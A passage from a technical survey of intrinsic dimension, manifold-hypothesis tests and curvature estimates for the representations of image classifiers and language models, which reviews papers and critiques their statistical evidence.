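| DINO, ResNet-50 | 57.9%–68.4% | 67.6% | 67.3% |
| I-JEPA, medium vision transformer | 49.0%–66.5% | 66.4% | 61.9% |

Choosing the model with the lowest dimension always avoided the poor models but did not find the best one. This rule did worse at choosing between similar models. When only the learning rate of VICReg varied, accuracy ranged from 62.2% to 66.5%, and the rule picked a model with 62.3%. Estimating the dimension is faster than training a linear classifier, taking about two minutes for ResNet-50 instead of more than an hour.

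The two measures in the table correlate with accuracy in opposite directions. Across the pretrained models, effective rank had a rank correlation of +0.49 with accuracy. During the training of one DINO model, intrinsic dimension fell while effective rank rose. Good representations in these experiments had low intrinsic dimension but spread their variation over many directions.

### Bounds from 2026

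Classical bounds on test error grow with the complexity of the model, usually some function of its weights, and ignore the structure of the data. Two recent papers use the trained network's representations instead. (The bounds based on the path of the weights during training concern a different dimension.)

In *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) bound the expected loss $R$ of a fixed, trained network by its average loss $\hat R_n$ on $n$ examples plus several other terms. The main one is

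$$R - \hat R_n \;\lesssim\; L\,C\,n^{-1/d} + \dots$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the representations at a chosen layer, $C$ is a constant, and $L$ limits how fast the loss can change as the representation moves. The proof uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance one would have to move probability to turn the sample into the full distribution. In $d$ dimensions this distance shrinks about as fast as $n^{-1/d}$. A loss that changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance can then differ, on average, by at most $L$ times as much. The omitted terms cover chance and labels that the representation cannot predict. At the last layer no further computation follows, so the later layers' contribution to $L$ disappears.

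The bound is a weak explanation of why low-dimensional networks generalize. It requires examples that are independent of the network, which rules out the training set. For such examples and a bounded loss, Hoeffding's inequality already limits the gap to about $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension. With 10,000 examples this is 0.01, whereas $n^{-1/d}$ for $d=10$ is 0.40. The argument is stronger when one freezes a pretrained encoder and trains a new classifier on fresh examples, because it holds for every classifier with a limited slope, including one that depends on those examples.

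Yu and colleagues found that, in five ResNets, the CIFAR categories with a higher dimension in the last layer tended to have a larger gap between training and test loss. They also found lower dimensions in the more accurate of ten ConvNeXt image models and of twelve language models that classify whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation in the ResNets became stronger as the number of neighbours used in the estimate approached the size of the category, where the estimate describes the category's overall shape more than its local dimension. Some categories are also harder than others, which may raise both the dimension and the gap.

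Yu and colleagues then changed the dimension directly by narrowing the third layer of a six-layer network from 100 units to 10. The layer's dimension fell, but the generalization gap did not shrink consistently. The upper limit on the network's sensitivity grew at the same time, which fits their bound. Narrowing a layer evidently does not have the same effect as training a network that needs fewer dimensions.

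Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the problem of the fixed network. Their bound holds for all possible weights of a fully connected network at once, so it covers the trained ones. In simplified form it is

$$R - \hat R_n \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{L}(w_l + w_{l-1})\,e_{l-1}}$$

where $L$ is now the number of layers, $w_l$ is the width of layer $l$, and $e_l$ is its effective dimension, a smoothed count of the directions in which its representations extend. This is a linear measure, not an intrinsic dimension.

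For a network with ten layers of 1,000 units and 50,000 training examples, the bound is below 1 only if the average effective dimension is below 2.5, ignoring constants and logarithms. Li and Xu report that most layers of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 had an effective rank near zero, and that larger networks often had a lower total complexity. However, the proven bound also depends on the unknown distribution of the data, and computing it from the training set alone requires a further condition, which they leave as an open problem.

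### Better language models and higher peaks

Cheng and colleagues compared the dimension profiles of their five language models with the models' surprisal, or average prediction loss, which is lower when predictions are better. The comparison used three data points per model, one for each text collection.

| Feature of the main peak | Rank correlation with surprisal | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Layer at which it begins | 0.65 | 0.01 |
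| Height | −0.46 | 0.09 |

Better models therefore had earlier and possibly higher peaks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model which finishes analysing the text early has more layers left to refine its prediction.

The evidence is weak. The fifteen points come from only five models, so they are not independent and the p-values are too low. OPT's peak begins much later than the others', so much of the variation in onset comes from one model. The models also tokenize text differently, which can affect the average surprisal. Changes within a single model are better evidence about peak height. Pythia's peak did grow as training improved its predictions, but the scale of the estimates also changed.

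These results do not contradict those for image classifiers, because the two sets of results concern different layers. Training a classifier also raises the dimension in the middle layers and lowers it in the final ones.

### Why a high dimension can help

Some researchers argue that high dimension is useful even in the representation that a classifier receives. Cheng and colleagues cite theoretical neuroscience by Sorscher and colleagues that links high dimension to learning new categories from a few examples. They also cite Elmoznino and Bonner, who found that the best network models of the visual cortex benefit from high dimension. However, Cheng and colleagues also cite work that links low dimension to robustness against noise and to categories that a flat boundary can separate.

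A toy example shows how both can be right. Suppose the centres of two categories lie 2 units apart, and the members of each category scatter around their centre by a typical distance of 2, spread evenly over $D$ directions. We assign each point to the nearer centre. The standard deviation along the line between the centres is $2/\sqrt{D}$, and we misclassify a point if it lies more than 1 unit from its own centre towards the other. With $D=4$ this happens to about 16% of normally distributed points, and with $D=100$ to fewer than one in a million.

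The extra directions help in the two-category example because the total scatter stays fixed, so each direction gets less of it. In the earlier film review example, each new direction added scatter of its own, which made nearest neighbours less reliable. The benefit in the two-category example depends on the spread over linear directions. A curved set can have both a large spread and a low intrinsic dimension, and Mordacq and colleagues found this combination in good image models.

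### When to hope for a low or a high value

A lower intrinsic dimension in the layer that feeds a classifier suggests better generalization when the networks being compared have the same architecture and training set and similar training accuracy. The evidence is strongest within a single training run. A steady fall in dimension is consistent with a network learning general rules, while a clear rise late in training is a reason to check the labels and the test accuracy.

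A low dimension can also mean that the network has lost information. A network that gives every image the same representation has dimension zero and can do no better than chance. Mordacq and colleagues found the dimension less informative during the first ten passes through the training images, before the representations had a stable structure. The effective rank is also worth checking, since a collapsed representation scores low on both.

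When two models are compared on coherent inputs with the same estimator and scale, a high dimension is a better sign in the middle of the network than near the output, because later layers can still discard what they don't need. A high dimension may also help when the eventual task is unknown, because a layer that has discarded most differences between inputs may have discarded the ones the task requires.

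Labelled test data, if available, measure generalization more directly than dimension does. With 1,000 labelled images, the standard error of an accuracy near 90% is about one percentage point, which is small enough to distinguish the best of the five ResNets from the worst.

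## Testing whether representations lie on a manifold

A dimension estimator returns a number for any set of points, whether or not they lie on a manifold. Suppose half of a sample lies on a 10-dimensional piece and the other half on a separate 40-dimensional one. TwoNN inverts the average logarithm of the distance ratio, which is 1/10 on one piece and 1/40 on the other. The estimate is

$$\left(\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac1{10} + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac1{40}\right)^{-1} = 16$$

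although no point in the sample has a 16-dimensional neighbourhood. The manifold hypothesis therefore needs a test of its own. Researchers have tested it on the pixels of images and on the input vectors of language models. In both cases the results favour several pieces of different dimension over a single smooth manifold, but the evidence is weaker than the papers' titles suggest. For hidden layers there is less evidence still.

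### What would count against a manifold

A manifold looks like flat space near each of its points, and its dimension is the same everywhere within one connected piece. The table shows some ways a set can fail, or seem to fail, to meet these conditions.

| Feature | Example | Points within a small distance $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Varying dimension | A wire attached to a sheet | Grow like $r$ on the wire and $r^2$ on the sheet |
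| Crossing | The letter X | Twice as many at the centre as on an arm, but growing like $r$ at both |
| Cusp | The tip of a flat thorn, between $y = x^2$ and $y = -x^2$ | Grow like $r^3$ at the tip and $r^2$ inside |
| Separate pieces | Two circles | Grow like $r$ on both |

The two circles together still form a manifold, because both have dimension 1. Separate pieces conflict with the hypothesis only if their dimensions differ. A crossing is hard to detect from its centre, but easier from a point slightly to one side. As a ball around that point grows, it reaches the other arm, and for a while the number of data points inside the ball rises faster than its radius $r$.

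Local dimension estimates vary by chance even on a manifold, so differences between them are not enough to reject the hypothesis that the representations lie on one. On a perfect 20-dimensional manifold, most Levina-Bickel estimates from 20 neighbours would fall between 10 and 30.

A test must also limit how sharply the manifold can bend, because a curve that bends enough can pass through any finite set of points. Binnie and colleagues recommend setting a minimum reach. The reach is the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle's reach is its radius, and tighter bends make the reach smaller.

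Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan published a formal test of whether data lie near a manifold in 2016. The user chooses a dimension, a maximum volume, a minimum reach and an acceptable average squared distance from the manifold. Given enough random points, the algorithm returns one of two answers: some manifold roughly meets these limits, or none meets a version of them that is stricter by a constant factor. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) point out in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* that nobody can use the test in practice because the values of key constants are missing.

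### Images as a union of manifolds

Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) argue in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* that images lie on several separate manifolds of different dimensions. For example, a handwritten 8 should take more numbers to describe than a handwritten 1.

Brown and colleagues tested for separate pieces with generative networks that turn random noise into images. Such a network is continuous, and the noise fills one connected region, so its possible outputs also form one connected set. If real 2s and 8s lie on separate pieces, a network trained on both must also produce some shapes in between. They trained one network on each dataset, then a separate network for each category, using the same total computation. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower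 is better.

| Dataset | One network | One per category | One per random group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.1 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 51.2 | 36.8 | 61.1 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 89.8 | 83.7 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 146.7 | 133.3 | 154.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 145.0 | 209.9 | 146.5 |

Splitting by category clearly helped on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Splitting into random groups made the results worse on these datasets, so the extra parameters from using several networks can't explain the improvement. On the house-number dataset, the gain was smaller than the standard errors, and random groups did better than categories. On CIFAR-100, splitting by category did much worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to having too few images per category. Splitting it into clusters instead lowered the distance to 134.3.

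Brown and colleagues call disconnected data the simplest explanation. A thin bridge of rare images between two categories would probably have a similar effect, since a single network would have to cross it while producing few images there. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the regions between categories are sparse than that they are empty.

They then applied the corrected Levina-Bickel estimator to each category separately. The estimates varied widely between categories in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but not in the house-number dataset. The pattern mostly held for different numbers of neighbours, and subsampling showed that chance did not explain the variation. The estimator's downward bias in high dimensions would tend to hide such differences when categories are similar in size.

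These results are for raw pixels, and the structure of the data can change inside a network. A continuous layer can merge separate pieces or reduce them to the same dimension, though it cannot split a connected piece. Images that form a union of manifolds at the input may therefore form a single manifold in a later layer.

### Counting the tokens around a token

Robinson and colleagues tested the input embeddings of language models, the vectors that represent tokens before the first block. A model stores one vector for each token in its vocabulary, so GPT-2 has 50,257 vectors, each with 768 coordinates.

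For each token, the test counts how many other tokens lie within a distance $r$ and plots the logarithm of this count against the logarithm of $r$. On a manifold, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the dimension, as long as $r$ is small compared with the reach. If the slope changes significantly at the 0.001 level, Robinson and colleagues reject the manifold hypothesis at that token.

Data with small-scale variation on top of a larger structure would fail this test even if the structure were regular. They therefore also test a more permissive hypothesis, that the tokens lie on a fiber bundle. This is a space made by attaching a copy of the same small shape, the fiber, to every point of a larger shape, the base. A long, narrow strip is an example. Its base is a line along the length, and its fibers are short segments across the width. If $T$ is the whole space and $S$ the base, the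 number of points within $r$ should follow

$$N(r) \approx \begin{cases} a\,r^{\dim T} & r \le \rho \\ N(\rho) + b\,(r-\rho)^{\dim S} & r > \rho \end{cases}$$

where $\rho$ is the radius at which the ball outgrows the fiber, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. On the strip, the slope falls from 2 towards 1 as the ball grows, as described earlier. In a fiber bundle the slope may fall as the radius grows, but it may not rise. A rise could occur where the strip narrows to a wire. Around a point on the wire, the slope is 1 until the ball reaches the strip.

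Three symbols in GPT-2 illustrate the procedure, although none gave a result significant at the 0.001 level. The plot for "#" is a straight line with a slope of about 53. The slope for "¢" changes at a distance of about 3.9, which counts against a manifold but not a fiber bundle. The slope for "$" changes at 3.8 and again at 4.0, and the second change also counts against a fiber bundle.

The table gives the results for all four models. The last two columns show the median estimated dimension, with the range of the middle half of the tokens in brackets.

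| Model | Tokens | Reject manifold | Reject fiber bundle (smaller / larger radius) | Dimension, smaller radius | Dimension, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 | 389 (20–531) | 14 (8–32) |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 | 4,096 (4,096–4,096) | 11 (8–14) |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 | 48 (9–220) | 6 (5–9) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 | 108 (2–235) | 5 (2–145) |

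Robinson and colleagues conclude that none of the four vocabularies lies on a manifold of low curvature, and that three of them do not lie on a fiber bundle of low curvature either. They suggest that words with several meanings cause some of the irregularities, since a token such as "bank" would have to sit where two regions of meaning join. The tokens that fail the fiber bundle test include "affect", "wins" and "monitor", each of which can be a noun or a verb. But many English words have several meanings, so these examples would be good evidence only if such words were more common among the tokens that fail the test than in the rest of the vocabulary.

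### How strong the rejections are

The test rejects only about one token in a thousand, which is also the false-positive rate allowed by a 0.001 significance level. If every token were regular, the four vocabularies would produce about 50, 32, 32 and 50 rejections by chance, compared with the observed 68, 33, 40 and 54. Robinson and colleagues say their smallest p-values account for multiple testing. If that correction covers the whole vocabulary, chance cannot explain the counts. If it doesn't, most of the rejections could be false, though probably not all, because the lists for the four models contain 48 p-values below 0.0001, about three times as many as chance would give with one test per token.

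False alarms could also explain why Llemma and Mistral have different irregular tokens despite sharing a vocabulary. Robinson and colleagues take this difference as a sign that training shapes the geometry.

Uneven density can also change the slope. If tokens lie on a straight line, with one per unit of length up to a distance of 1 from the chosen token and ten per unit beyond that, the count is $2r$ up to $r = 1$ and $2 + 20(r-1)$ afterwards. The slope then jumps from 1 to 10 even though the line is smooth. A steep but gradual change in density would have nearly the same effect. The density around a token becomes constant in the limit of small $r$, but the test works far from that limit. With a slope of 53, the number of neighbours grows tenfold when the radius grows by only 4.4%, so the count gives no information about distances much shorter than the one to the nearest token.

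Even if a change in slope is real and density does not cause it, the test can't distinguish a cusp or crossing from a strongly curved manifold. Its reasoning applies only to radii below the reach, which Robinson and colleagues estimated by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. They acknowledge that if the true reach is smaller than their estimate, a highly curved manifold could still fit.

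The vocabulary is also a finite set, so its dimension is strictly zero. Unlike a collection of photographs, it is not a sample that we could add points to for finer detail. The hypothesis is therefore about an imagined continuous space from which the tokens might have come.

The variation in dimension between tokens is in some ways a better argument than the rejections. The local estimates for GPT-2 have at least three peaks, which Robinson and colleagues associate with different kinds of token, such as numbers and dates, whole English words, and word fragments. Sampling error alone would not produce peaks that match kinds of token, although differences in density might. The estimated dimensions are less reliable. Llemma's median of 4,096 at the smaller radius equals the width of the layer, and 32,016 tokens are far too few to measure such a dimension.

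### Stratified spaces and hidden layers

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 replace the single manifold with a stratified space, which is a set made of manifolds, called strata, that may differ in dimension and may touch. For example, a wire attached to a sheet has a two-dimensional stratum (the sheet), a one-dimensional stratum (the wire), and a zero-dimensional stratum at the point where they meet. The union of manifolds that Brown and colleagues propose is a special case in which the strata do not touch.

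*Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (2025) describes the input embeddings of a model with 32,016 tokens and a width of 4,096 as a stratified space whose strata each have at most 14 dimensions. Llemma has the same vocabulary size and width, but its median estimated dimension at the smaller radius was 4,096. At the larger radius, most of its estimates were between 8 and 14, which agrees much better with the limit of 14. So even the dimensions of the strata depend on scale.

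*Unraveling the Localized Latents* (2025) looks for strata by training a mixture of experts on the embeddings of language models. Each expert describes an embedding as a combination of learned patterns, and the maximum number of patterns differs between experts. If texts from different domains go to different experts, this may reveal strata. But the method would divide any varied dataset, including one from a single curved manifold, so it is more useful for exploring the hypothesis than for testing it.

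Irregular input embeddings need not make the hidden layers irregular, because each layer moves the vectors and mixes in context. Robinson and colleagues prove a theorem about when irregularities survive. Suppose the vocabulary fits inside a $d$-dimensional manifold, the context holds $w$ tokens and the vectors have $\ell$ coordinates. For almost every possible transformer, the outputs preserve the shape of the input set, including its irregularities, if one collects $m$ output tokens with

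$$\frac{2wd}{\ell} < m \le w$$

For Mistral, with $d = 48$ and $w = \ell = 4{,}096$, 97 tokens are enough. GPT-2 and Llemma meet the condition only with the lower dimension estimates from the larger radius. A theorem about almost every transformer may not hold for a trained one, since training selects very special weights. Robinson and colleagues predict that answers will be less stable when prompts contain irregular tokens, but leave testing this to future work.

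Direct evidence from inside networks consists mostly of local dimension estimates. *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025) estimated local dimension from how the number of neighbours grows with distance in the latent space of an agent that had learned a game by trial and error. The dimension changed as the agent moved through the game, and was higher near goals and in complex situations where the agent seemed unsure what to do. The paper interprets this variation as a sign of stratified structure.

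Osman and colleagues compared passages ending in the same word with passages ending in different words. Their results suggest that representations in language models form something like a fiber bundle. The base would be the arrangement of different words, and each fiber would hold one word in its many contexts. All fibers in a true bundle have the same dimension, but in the study's matched comparison, single prepositions varied in more dimensions than single nouns. This would count against a bundle if it reflects more than a difference in density or curvature.

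*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* argues from low estimated dimension and uniformly low curvature that the hidden layers of GPT-2, OPT and Pythia contain smooth manifolds. These measurements do not rule out a stratified space made of gently curved pieces, which could give the same averages. Fitz, Romero and Schneider (2026), in *Hidden Holes*, track the topological complexity of GPT-style models across layers and during training. Holes in the data do not settle whether it lies on a smooth manifold either, because a smooth manifold such as a ring can also have a hole.

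The test by Robinson and colleagues works on any set of points, so it could be applied to hidden layers. It would be more informative there, because researchers can keep adding passages until the neighbourhoods are small. They could also check whether the same places stay irregular in a fresh sample, since false alarms would not recur. Running the test on an artificial manifold with the same dimension and similarly uneven density would show how many rejections to expect without any real irregularity.

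### Which weaker claims survive

For most tokens, the test did not reject even the strict hypothesis. This doesn't show that they lie on a manifold, because the data may be too sparse for the test to detect a violation. The result is also compatible with local versions of the hypothesis. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) assumes only that a smooth manifold approximates the embeddings within each sufficiently small neighbourhood of related meanings. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) likewise divides a middle layer's representations into locally coherent regions without assuming that the regions join smoothly. For a finite set of points, both assumptions are nontrivial only if the neighbourhoods contain many points and the approximating manifold bends gently.

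The best-supported of the weaker claims is that the effective dimension is low around most points. At the larger radius, the median estimate for input embeddings was between 5 and 14 in all four models, and estimates for hidden layers are usually in the tens or lower. This claim requires only that the number of neighbours grows slowly with distance over the range considered, so it can hold even if the points don't lie on a manifold. Some of the theory that links low dimension to easier learning doesn't assume a manifold either.

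There is not enough evidence to treat a single estimate as the dimension of a whole layer. If the local dimension varies, a TwoNN estimate is roughly the harmonic mean of the local values, which gives the most weight to the lowest ones. For two equal pieces with dimensions 10 and 40, the estimate would be 16. Raising the higher dimension to 400 would increase the estimate only to 19.5, while raising the lower one to 20 instead would increase it to 27. A study of varied inputs should therefore also report separate estimates for groups likely to differ, such as image categories or kinds of word, using the same number of points for each.

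## Measuring how curved the representations are

A set with a low intrinsic dimension can be flat, like a sheet of paper on a table, or curved, like the same sheet rolled up. In image classifiers, the linear dimension is much higher than the intrinsic dimension, which suggests that the representations are curved. How strongly representations curve is much less certain. The few direct measurements in language models use samples that are too small.

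### The gap between linear and intrinsic dimension

A flat set with intrinsic dimension $d$ varies along only $d$ principal components, so its linear dimension can't exceed $d$. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* compares the two dimensions in the last hidden layer of VGG-16. The linear dimension was about 200, while the TwoNN estimate of the intrinsic dimension was about 18.

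Ansuini and colleagues also looked for a sudden drop in the eigenvalues. If the representations filled a flat, 18-dimensional space with slight noise around it, the first 18 eigenvalues would be large and the rest small. Instead, the eigenvalues declined smoothly, and the researchers take this alone as a sign of curvature. The smooth decline is evidence against a flat, 18-dimensional space, but a flat cloud of several hundred dimensions would produce the same pattern if its variance fell gradually from one direction to the next.

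They calculated the linear dimension after rescaling every unit to the same variance, so a rarely active unit counted as much as any other. This may have raised the figure of 200, although they report similar results without the rescaling.

A gap can also arise without bending. For example, 100 straight wires that cross at one point, each along its own axis, have an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a linear dimension of 90. In a layer, the wires could correspond to categories, or to groups within a category, that vary in different directions.

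### What the Gaussian comparison rules out

Estimator bias could cause part of the gap, because TwoNN underestimates high intrinsic dimensions. For 2,000 points from a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in 200 directions, TwoNN would give only about 70.

To test whether bias explains the gap, Ansuini and colleagues compared the layer's representations with the Gaussian data described earlier, which have the same covariance and therefore the same linear dimension, but no curvature. The Gaussian estimate was much higher than the layer's. It was more likely around 100 than about 1,800, the value implied by the paper's description of it as two orders of magnitude larger. TwoNN could hardly return 1,800 for a few thousand points with a linear dimension of 200, and the plot's axis has labels only at 10 and 100.

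The comparison rules out a flat Gaussian cloud whose estimate drops to 18 through bias alone, but it doesn't rule out other flat shapes. For example, the 100 wires are all straight, yet a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance would fill 100 dimensions and get a far higher estimate than the wires. The layer therefore has some structure that its covariance doesn't describe, which could be curvature, clusters or crossing flat pieces. To narrow this down, one could divide the representations into clusters and replace each cluster with Gaussian points of the same covariance. If the estimate stayed near 18, clusters would be enough to explain the gap.

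The linear dimension had nearly the same profile in a trained and an untrained VGG-16, while the TwoNN profile was humped in the trained network and flat in the untrained one. But Schulte and Rügamer found that spectral entropy, another linear measure, closely follows the nearest-neighbour estimates in trained networks, so this contrast may depend on the choice of linear measure.

### How a local fit measures curvature

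*Efficient Mean Curvature Computation on High-Dimensional Data Manifolds* (2026) distinguishes the lengths and angles within a manifold from how the manifold bends in the surrounding space. Rolling up a sheet of paper, for example, changes how the sheet bends but not the lengths and angles within it. Studies of representations measure how the manifold bends.

For a circle of radius $R$, draw the tangent line at one point. At a small distance $x$ along this line, the circle has moved away from it by about $x^2/(2R)$. The second derivative of this height is $1/R$, which is the curvature. A $d$-dimensional manifold in a layer of width $D$ has a tangent plane with $d$ directions, and it can bend away from that plane in $D-d$ perpendicular directions. In each of these, the height above the plane is approximately

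$$h_\alpha(u) \approx \tfrac12\, u^\top H_\alpha\, u$$

where $u$ is the position on the plane and $H_\alpha$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives for perpendicular direction $\alpha$. The eigenvalues of the Hessians are the principal curvatures. To estimate them, one collects points close to the chosen one, finds the tangent plane with PCA, and fits a quadratic function to the heights.

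The fit needs many neighbours because a Hessian has $d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries, or 210 in 20 dimensions, and the fit must also estimate 20 slopes. *Curvature-Aware Radius Shrinkage for Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2026) warns that the result is fragile when the neighbourhood holds barely more points than there are unknowns. But the neighbourhood must also be small, or the quadratic approximation fails.

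In *Non-Asymptotic Rates for Manifold, Tangent Space, and Curvature Estimation*, Aamari and Levrard (2017) proved worst-case rates for how fast the error can shrink as the number of points $n$ grows. No estimator can beat these rates on all manifolds with $k$ bounded derivatives.

| Quantity | Error shrinks like | Increase in data that halves the error, for $k=3$ and $d=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the manifold | $n^{-k/d}$ | 100-fold |
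| Tangent planes | $n^{-(k-1)/d}$ | 1,000-fold |
| Curvature | $n^{-(k-2)/d}$ | 1,000,000-fold |

These rates do not depend on the width of the layer, but they hold only if the manifold has a minimum reach. If two parts of the manifold can be arbitrarily close to each other, nobody can tell which part the nearby points belong to, and no sample size guarantees a good estimate.

### Curvature across the layers of image classifiers

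Kaufman and Azencot (2023), in *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds*, generated near-copies of each image to get enough neighbours. They split the image into a sum of simple patterns and removed every possible combination of the ten weakest, which gave 1,024 near-copies. They ran these through the network and fitted the Hessians at each layer, using TwoNN on the original images to set $d$. As a summary, they averaged the absolute values of all the principal curvatures.

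In three VGG and three ResNet networks, each trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, the average curvature rose steeply after the input, stayed level for most of the network and rose again at the output. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it was 0.00016 for the pixels, around 0.1 on the plateau and 3.0 at the output. In untrained networks, the curvature fell to almost zero in the last layers.

The value for the pixels is low because of how the near-copies are made. Removing a pattern subtracts a fixed set of numbers from the image, so the near-copies are the corners of a flat, ten-dimensional box. The first rise shows that the network bends this box, but it does not show whether the original photographs lie on a curved set.

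Layer width also affects the average. A circle of radius 1 in a plane has one perpendicular direction and a curvature of 1. In a space with 3,072 coordinates, the number in a CIFAR-10 image, the same circle has 3,071 perpendicular directions but bends in only one of them, so its average curvature drops to 0.0003. The output layer for CIFAR-10 has just ten units, so part of the final rise may come from averaging over fewer directions. Consistent with this, the final rise was smaller for CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and Kaufman and Azencot found only a mild rise in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Width can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained networks have the same widths and no final rise.

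Curvature also depends on the size of the activations. Making all activations ten times as large divides the curvature by ten but doesn't change a TwoNN estimate. Multiplying the curvature by the radius of the neighbourhood cancels the effect of scale and would make comparisons between layers fairer.

Kaufman and Azencot also relate curvature to accuracy. They take the difference in curvature between the last two layers and divide it by the average curvature over all layers. This value was larger in more accurate networks, and it grew as a ResNet-18 trained. They also trained the networks on 10, 20 and up to 100 categories of CIFAR-100, and the value again correlated with accuracy. This experiment is confounded because a network with fewer categories has an easier task and normally a narrower output layer. Their comparison of four ResNet-50 networks avoids this problem, though four networks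 are too few to establish a general rule. The value was 8 without regularization (measures against overfitting) and 13 or 14 with three different kinds, which also improved accuracy.

The gap between linear and intrinsic dimension did not follow the measured curvature across the layers of ResNet-18. In the first layer, for example, the gap was large and the curvature was tiny. Even with perfect measurements, the gap need not follow curvature, because it can show that a connected set bends but not how sharply. Circles with radii of 1 and 1,000 both have a linear dimension of 2 and an intrinsic dimension of 1, but their curvatures differ by a factor of 1,000.

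### Flattening and linear separation

An older idea from vision research is that each stage of processing untangles and flattens the sets of responses for different objects until a linear classifier can separate them. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) measures how separable these sets are. Suppose a layer has $N$ units and we assign $P$ objects at random to two groups. The classification capacity is the largest ratio $P/N$ at which a flat boundary can be expected to separate the groups. It is 2 if every image of an object gives the same representation, and $2/M$ if each object consists of $M$ unrelated points.

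In AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, capacity increased with depth, mostly in the last layers. Cohen and colleagues attribute this increase to two properties of the sets, an effective dimension and a radius relative to the distance between their centres. This dimension describes the spread of the points that determine the boundary, so it is not an intrinsic dimension. In AlexNet, the dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last hidden layer, and the radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. An untrained network showed little improvement, and randomly regrouping the images removed the improvement.

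Replacing each set with a ball of the same dimension and radius gave nearly the same capacity, so these two numbers largely determine how well the sets can be separated. The fall in dimension raised capacity more than the change in radius did. With the radius held at its value for the pixels, the balls still reached 90% of the actual capacity in early layers and 55% in the last ones. With the dimension held fixed instead, capacity barely improved. The correlations between the centres of different sets also fell with depth, which raised capacity further.

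None of this requires the sets to become flat. If a whole circle lies on one side of a flat boundary, so does the disc inside it, which makes the circle as easy to separate from other sets as the disc. Shrinking a set can also make it easier to separate while increasing its curvature. When a circle's radius shrinks from 1.4 to 0.8, its curvature rises from 0.71 to 1.25. The results of Cohen and colleagues are therefore compatible with high curvature in the last layer.

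Ansuini and colleagues conclude that categories may become linearly separable through a reduction in dimension rather than through flattening. This explanation fits the capacity measurements better than literal flattening does. Earlier studies of curvature had mixed results, however. Kaufman and Azencot cite one that found that sets flatten with depth in a small network, and another in which random networks made a circular path more curved.

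### Curvature in language models

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* bases its case for smooth manifolds partly on two curvature measurements. The first fits a flat plane to the neighbours of each token's representation and calculates the share of variance the plane doesn't capture, which was about 0.00001 in every layer. The second measures how much the plane turns between neighbouring points, and this amount "remains bounded".

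Neither result is strong evidence of low curvature, because a neighbourhood with enough points for a quadratic fit is not local. In 20 dimensions the fit has 230 unknowns, so it needs at least 230 points. Each layer's sample has 1,800 points, and if these fill a 20-dimensional ball evenly, the 230 nearest the centre extend 90% of the way to the edge.

A tiny leftover share can also have other causes. A plane with almost as many directions as there are neighbours fits them almost exactly, however curved the set is. A few coordinates with enormous variance would also make the share tiny, because they would dominate the total. The second measure's values are bounded in any finite set of measurements.

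In *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings*, Konior, Quemy and colleagues (2026) avoid estimates from neighbours because these are unstable and sensitive to sampling density. They train a small network on token representations from BERT and use its Jacobian to describe how it stretches the space around each token. Combining these descriptions over a sentence gave better results than averaging the token vectors on three of four classification tasks. But an untrained version of the small network already gave most of the improvement, so the result is weak evidence about whether BERT's representations are curved.

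Several other studies from 2026 use "curvature" for the turning of a path. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) follows the representation $x_t$ from one token to the next and measures the angle between successive steps:

$$c_t = \arccos \frac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\lVert v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t+1}\rVert}, \qquad v_t = x_{t+1} - x_t$$

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) uses the same angle, along with the radius of the circle through three points of the path. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) instead follows one word from layer to layer. According to *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026), Hosseini and Fedorenko found in 2023 that the paths from token to token straighten during training, more in the intermediate layers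 than in the last.

These angles can be calculated from a single text because the calculation does not use neighbouring points, but they do not measure the curvature of a manifold. A path through points drawn independently from a flat, high-dimensional Gaussian cloud would turn by about 120 degrees at each step. A path can also be straight on a curved surface, such as a line along the length of a cylinder.

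More text would make direct measurements of curvature more accurate, but halving the error for a 20-dimensional set could take a million times as much. By the same scaling, a two-dimensional set would need only four times as much, so curvature should be far easier to measure in the low-dimensional sets that represent single features.

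## How the dimension of a layer relates to its features

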